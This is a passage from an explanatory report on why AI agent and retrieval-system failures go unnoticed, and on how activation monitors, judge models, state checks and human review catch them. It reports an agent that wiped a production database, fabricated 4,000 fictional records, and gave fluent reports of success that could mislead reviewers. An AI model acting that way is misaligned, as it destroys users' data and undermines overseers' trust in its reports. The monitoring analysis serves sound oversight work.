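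The case gives little support to the thesis that failures last because organisations keep evidence from people who could act on it. The evidence was in the manual and the database, and Replit responded within about two days. Replit's *Data recovery* now describes how to restore each kind of database, with seven days of history for live databases on the Core plan. But Replit's instructions for finding out which database an app uses still include asking the agent.

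### Why a failed run can look normal

An agent works in a loop of reading the situation, choosing an action, calling a tool and reading the result. Pan and colleagues point out that this loop can fail even when every output looks plausible, for example because the agent relies on an outdated note or skips a check. In one example, a maintenance assistant retrieves a superseded procedure, the model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. Small error rates also add up over many steps. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and never corrects a mistake, about 40% of its 50-step tasks will contain an error.

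Tools often give no warning when an agent makes a mistake, because they return an error only when a command cannot run. A valid command to delete the wrong records runs without an error. An empty search result may mean that the customer does not exist or that the agent misspelt the name.

The software between the agent and the model can also fail without any immediate sign. *Failure Atlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) describes five faults in gateways, programs that pass requests from applications to several model providers. In one, the gateway gave several simultaneous tool calls the same number, so the receiving program joined their instructions into one unreadable string. The error appeared only on the next turn, where it looked like a network problem. In another, parallel conversations overwrote one another's history. The system's score for preserving context fell from almost perfect with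 five simultaneous conversations to about 28% with 100, yet every request still returned a success code.

Pandey and Singh argue that engineering records undercount silent faults. Engineers investigate and write up loud faults because these trigger alerts, but finding a silent one takes luck or an unusual measurement. A developer found the numbering fault while reading the raw data stream to investigate another error, and Pandey and Singh found the overwritten histories only because they were testing how well conversations kept their continuity.

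Two of their five faults are silent, but five faults are far too few to show how common silent ones are. Their inclusion rules probably add to the bias they describe. They accepted only faults with a known mechanism and rejected general complaints such as "the model got worse", but a silent fault often first appears as such a complaint, as Claude's did. The same bias affects Bajaj's finding that about half of public incidents were silent.

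### Detecting failed runs without labels

A company that runs thousands of agent tasks a day rarely has a list of which ones failed. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) tested whether a monitor could find the failures without such a list. They used τ-bench, a test in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop. A run succeeds if the database ends up in the right state, whatever the agent wrote to the customer. In their main data set, a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, succeeded in only 64 of 660 runs.

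Their main method uses the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally before it produces each word. At each step t, they recorded the d activations just before the agent acted, and measured how far these were from their usual values:

zₜ = √[ (1/d) × Σ ((hₜᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ)² ].

Here hₜᵢ is the i-th activation at that step, and μᵢ and σᵢ are its mean and standard deviation in successful runs. A run's score is its largest zₜ, so one very unusual step is enough to give the whole run a high score. The method needs some runs that the company knows succeeded, but no examples of failure. It also needs access to the activations, which a deployer using a closed model through an API does not normally have.

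The table gives each signal's AUC, here the probability that a failed run scores higher than a successful one.

| Signal | AUC |
|---|---|
| Unusual activations | 0.79 |
| Number of steps | 0.72 |
| Repeated actions | 0.67 |
| Length of the transcript | 0.64 |
| Text unlike that of successful runs | 0.55 |
| Judgement of a second model | 0.43 |

Activations were the best signal of failure, but the number of steps did nearly as well, and the two confidence intervals overlap. Length is an unreliable signal because failed airline runs tended to be longer than successful ones, while failed shop runs were slightly shorter.

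The second model, Mistral-24B, judged 99% of the runs to be failures. Since 90% had failed, it was right about nine times in ten, but its verdicts gave almost no information about which runs had failed. Its probabilities also ranked the runs no better than chance. Naagarajan and Streif explain that a successful run and an abandoned one can end with the same polite handover to a human.

Failures in which no tool returned an error are the hardest to detect. Using activations to distinguish 73 such failures from 62 successes gave an AUC of only 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.52 to 0.72).

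Even a useful ranking produces mostly false alarms when failures are rare. If a share π of runs fail, and the monitor flags a share s of the failures and a share a of the good runs, then

share of alerts that are real = πs / (πs + (1 − π)a).

Naagarajan and Streif report that when the monitor's false-alarm rate is set at 10%, 25% of its alerts are real if 5% of runs fail, and 6% are real if 1% fail. These figures imply that the monitor catches about 63% of failures. In 1,000 runs with 50 failures, it would flag about 32 of the failures and 95 good runs. Naagarajan and Streif therefore recommend using it to choose which runs people should review, not to replace human review.

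### Why blaming the last step scores well

Naagarajan and Streif also tested methods for locating the failure within a run. They replayed each failed run to find its decisive step, the earliest change to the database after which the correct actions could no longer produce the right result. Of the 596 failures, 66 (11%) had one. In the others, the agent stopped while success was still possible, so by convention they labelled the point where it gave up, which is nearly always at the end of the run.

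As a result, a rule that always picks the last step, without reading anything, was right in 67% to 96% of cases in three of the test groups, while the activation-based method was right in 12% to 53%. When Naagarajan and Streif counted only failures with a decisive step that replay could confirm, the labelled steps were closer to the middle of the run, and the last-step rule did little better than chance.

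An accuracy of 80% may therefore mean that a method interprets the runs correctly or that most labels are at the end. Naagarajan and Streif recommend subtracting the accuracy of the best rule that uses only position. If a method is right 53% of the time and the last-step rule is right 88% of the time, the method scores −35 points.

But an answer can score low against these labels and still be useful. Model judges tended to name an early cause instead of the point where the agent gave up, and an engineer trying to prevent the next failure might prefer that answer. When Naagarajan and Streif explained the labelling convention to one judge, its accuracy in one group rose from 41% to 85%. In another benchmark, 81% of 143 runs contained more than one error, so it may be wrong to ask for a single faulty step.

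Stronger agents may also fail in different ways. In a newer version of τ-bench, 63% of GPT-4.1's failures in the shop tasks and 87% in telephone support had a confirmed decisive step. The last-step rule would probably do much worse there.

### Merged and separate scores

A system that retrieves documents and then writes an answer has far fewer stages than an agent's run, but its overall score may still not show which stage failed. Suppose the score is retrieval quality multiplied by writing quality. Good retrieval (0.9) with poor writing (0.6) gives 0.54, and so does the reverse. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that the two cases need different repairs. A retrieval failure suggests a problem with the search or the index, while a writing failure suggests one with the instructions or the model.

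*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026) proves a general version of this. No score that varies continuously with the quality of two or more stages can identify the quality of each, and a system with k stages needs at least k independent scores. A single score may still be enough to decide whether to release a system, but not to decide which stage to repair.

Scores named for a specific property can have the same defect. Guo tested a widely used "faithfulness" score, which is supposed to measure whether the answer follows from the retrieved documents. It fell from 0.88 to 0.74 when Guo used a weaker writing model, and to 0.71 when Guo kept the stronger model but replaced the top-ranked document. A team that saw a score of about 0.72 could not have told which change had caused it.

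Guo then gave practitioners evaluation reports on a system with two planted faults. The retriever supplied outdated documents, and the writing model made statements that the documents did not support. To diagnose the system correctly, practitioners had to identify both faults.

| Study | Scores shown | People | Found both faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Merged | 24 | 3 (12.5%) |
| First | Separate (same people) | 24 | 21 (87.5%) |
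| Second | Merged | 11 | 3 (27%) |
| Second | Separate | 11 | 9 (82%) |
| Second | None | 10 | 4 (40%) |

Three-quarters of the people in the first study proposed repairing the writing model first when they saw merged scores. Everyone saw the merged scores before the separate ones, so some of the improvement with the separate scores may have come from looking at the same problem twice. The second study avoided this by assigning people to groups at random, and found a similar gap.

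But the groups were very small. Guo reports a p-value of 0.012 for separate against merged scores in the second study, but a two-sided Fisher's exact test on 9 of 11 and 3 of 11 gives about 0.03, which is above the 0.017 threshold Guo set to allow for three comparisons. People with merged scores did no better than those with none, but one more correct answer in the merged group would have made the two groups nearly equal. Guo acknowledges that the sample is too small to show that merged scores do harm.

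The planted faults also suited the separate scores, because those scores covered both stages. Guo estimates that 48% of failures in such systems are of kinds that none of three common scoring tools is meant to measure. Correct answers can also hide a fault. In a system for medical questions, *RAG-X* (2026) found that much of the apparent success did not depend on the retrieved documents. A model that answers from memory will look accurate until a guideline changes, and then its answers will be out of date.

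Experienced developers seem to check the stages separately without being told to. *RAG Without the Lag* (2025) reports that they looked at the retrieved passages first, and that some pasted questions straight into the retriever.

### Evidence that does not come from the agent

The most direct evidence of what an agent did is the state of the world afterwards. In the Replit incident, a separate program that counted the records every hour would have shown the number of executives falling from more than 1,200 to zero. But fake records can also produce the expected count. Lemkin's agent had also filled a database with 4,000 fictional people, and catching that would have required comparing some of the records with an outside source.

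A state check also has to detect changes that nobody requested. After a refund, one customer's account should show the refund and all the others should be unchanged. Writing such a check requires knowing the correct result in advance, which is feasible for refunds and bookings but not for a research report or a website redesign.

State checks can show that a run failed but usually not where, so companies also need full traces, which record every command and every tool's exact response. The platform should write the trace somewhere the agent cannot alter it. It should also record both ends of each connection, because in the gateway fault that joined the tool calls, the calls were correct when the provider sent them. With a trace and a copy of the original database, engineers can replay a run to look for a step that caused the failure. But traces are long and may contain private data, and people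 seldom read one unless they already suspect that run.

A second model can read every trace cheaply, but its verdict is weaker evidence than a direct check of the system's state. Naagarajan and Streif cite similar work in which no combination of five judges and five prompt styles had an AUC above 0.65. Their own judge was one mid-sized model with a single prompt, so a stronger model might do better, but no judge, however capable, can reliably verify a database change from a transcript that does not show the result.

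The research group Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that models preferred their own output to better human work, so a company that uses the same model to do a task and judge the result should expect lenient marks. It can also be hard to know whether a developer's own checks would catch a problem. In October 2026 the evaluation group METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk from its models.

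People can assess work that has no single correct result, but their time is expensive. If 1% of runs fail silently, a company has to review about 300 random runs for a 95% chance of including at least one failure. At ten minutes each, that takes 50 hours. Reviewers should inspect the result before they read the agent's report, since a fluent account of success may sway their judgment.

A monitor can help reviewers find more failures. At a 5% failure rate, the 127 runs that the activation monitor would flag out of 1,000 would contain about 32 failures, while 127 random runs would contain about six. But a company that reviews only flagged runs learns nothing about the failures its monitor misses, just as the Dutch tax administration learned nothing about errors in claims that nobody checked. If the company also reviewed 25 random runs a day, after a month it could estimate a 5% failure rate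 to within about 1.6 percentage points.
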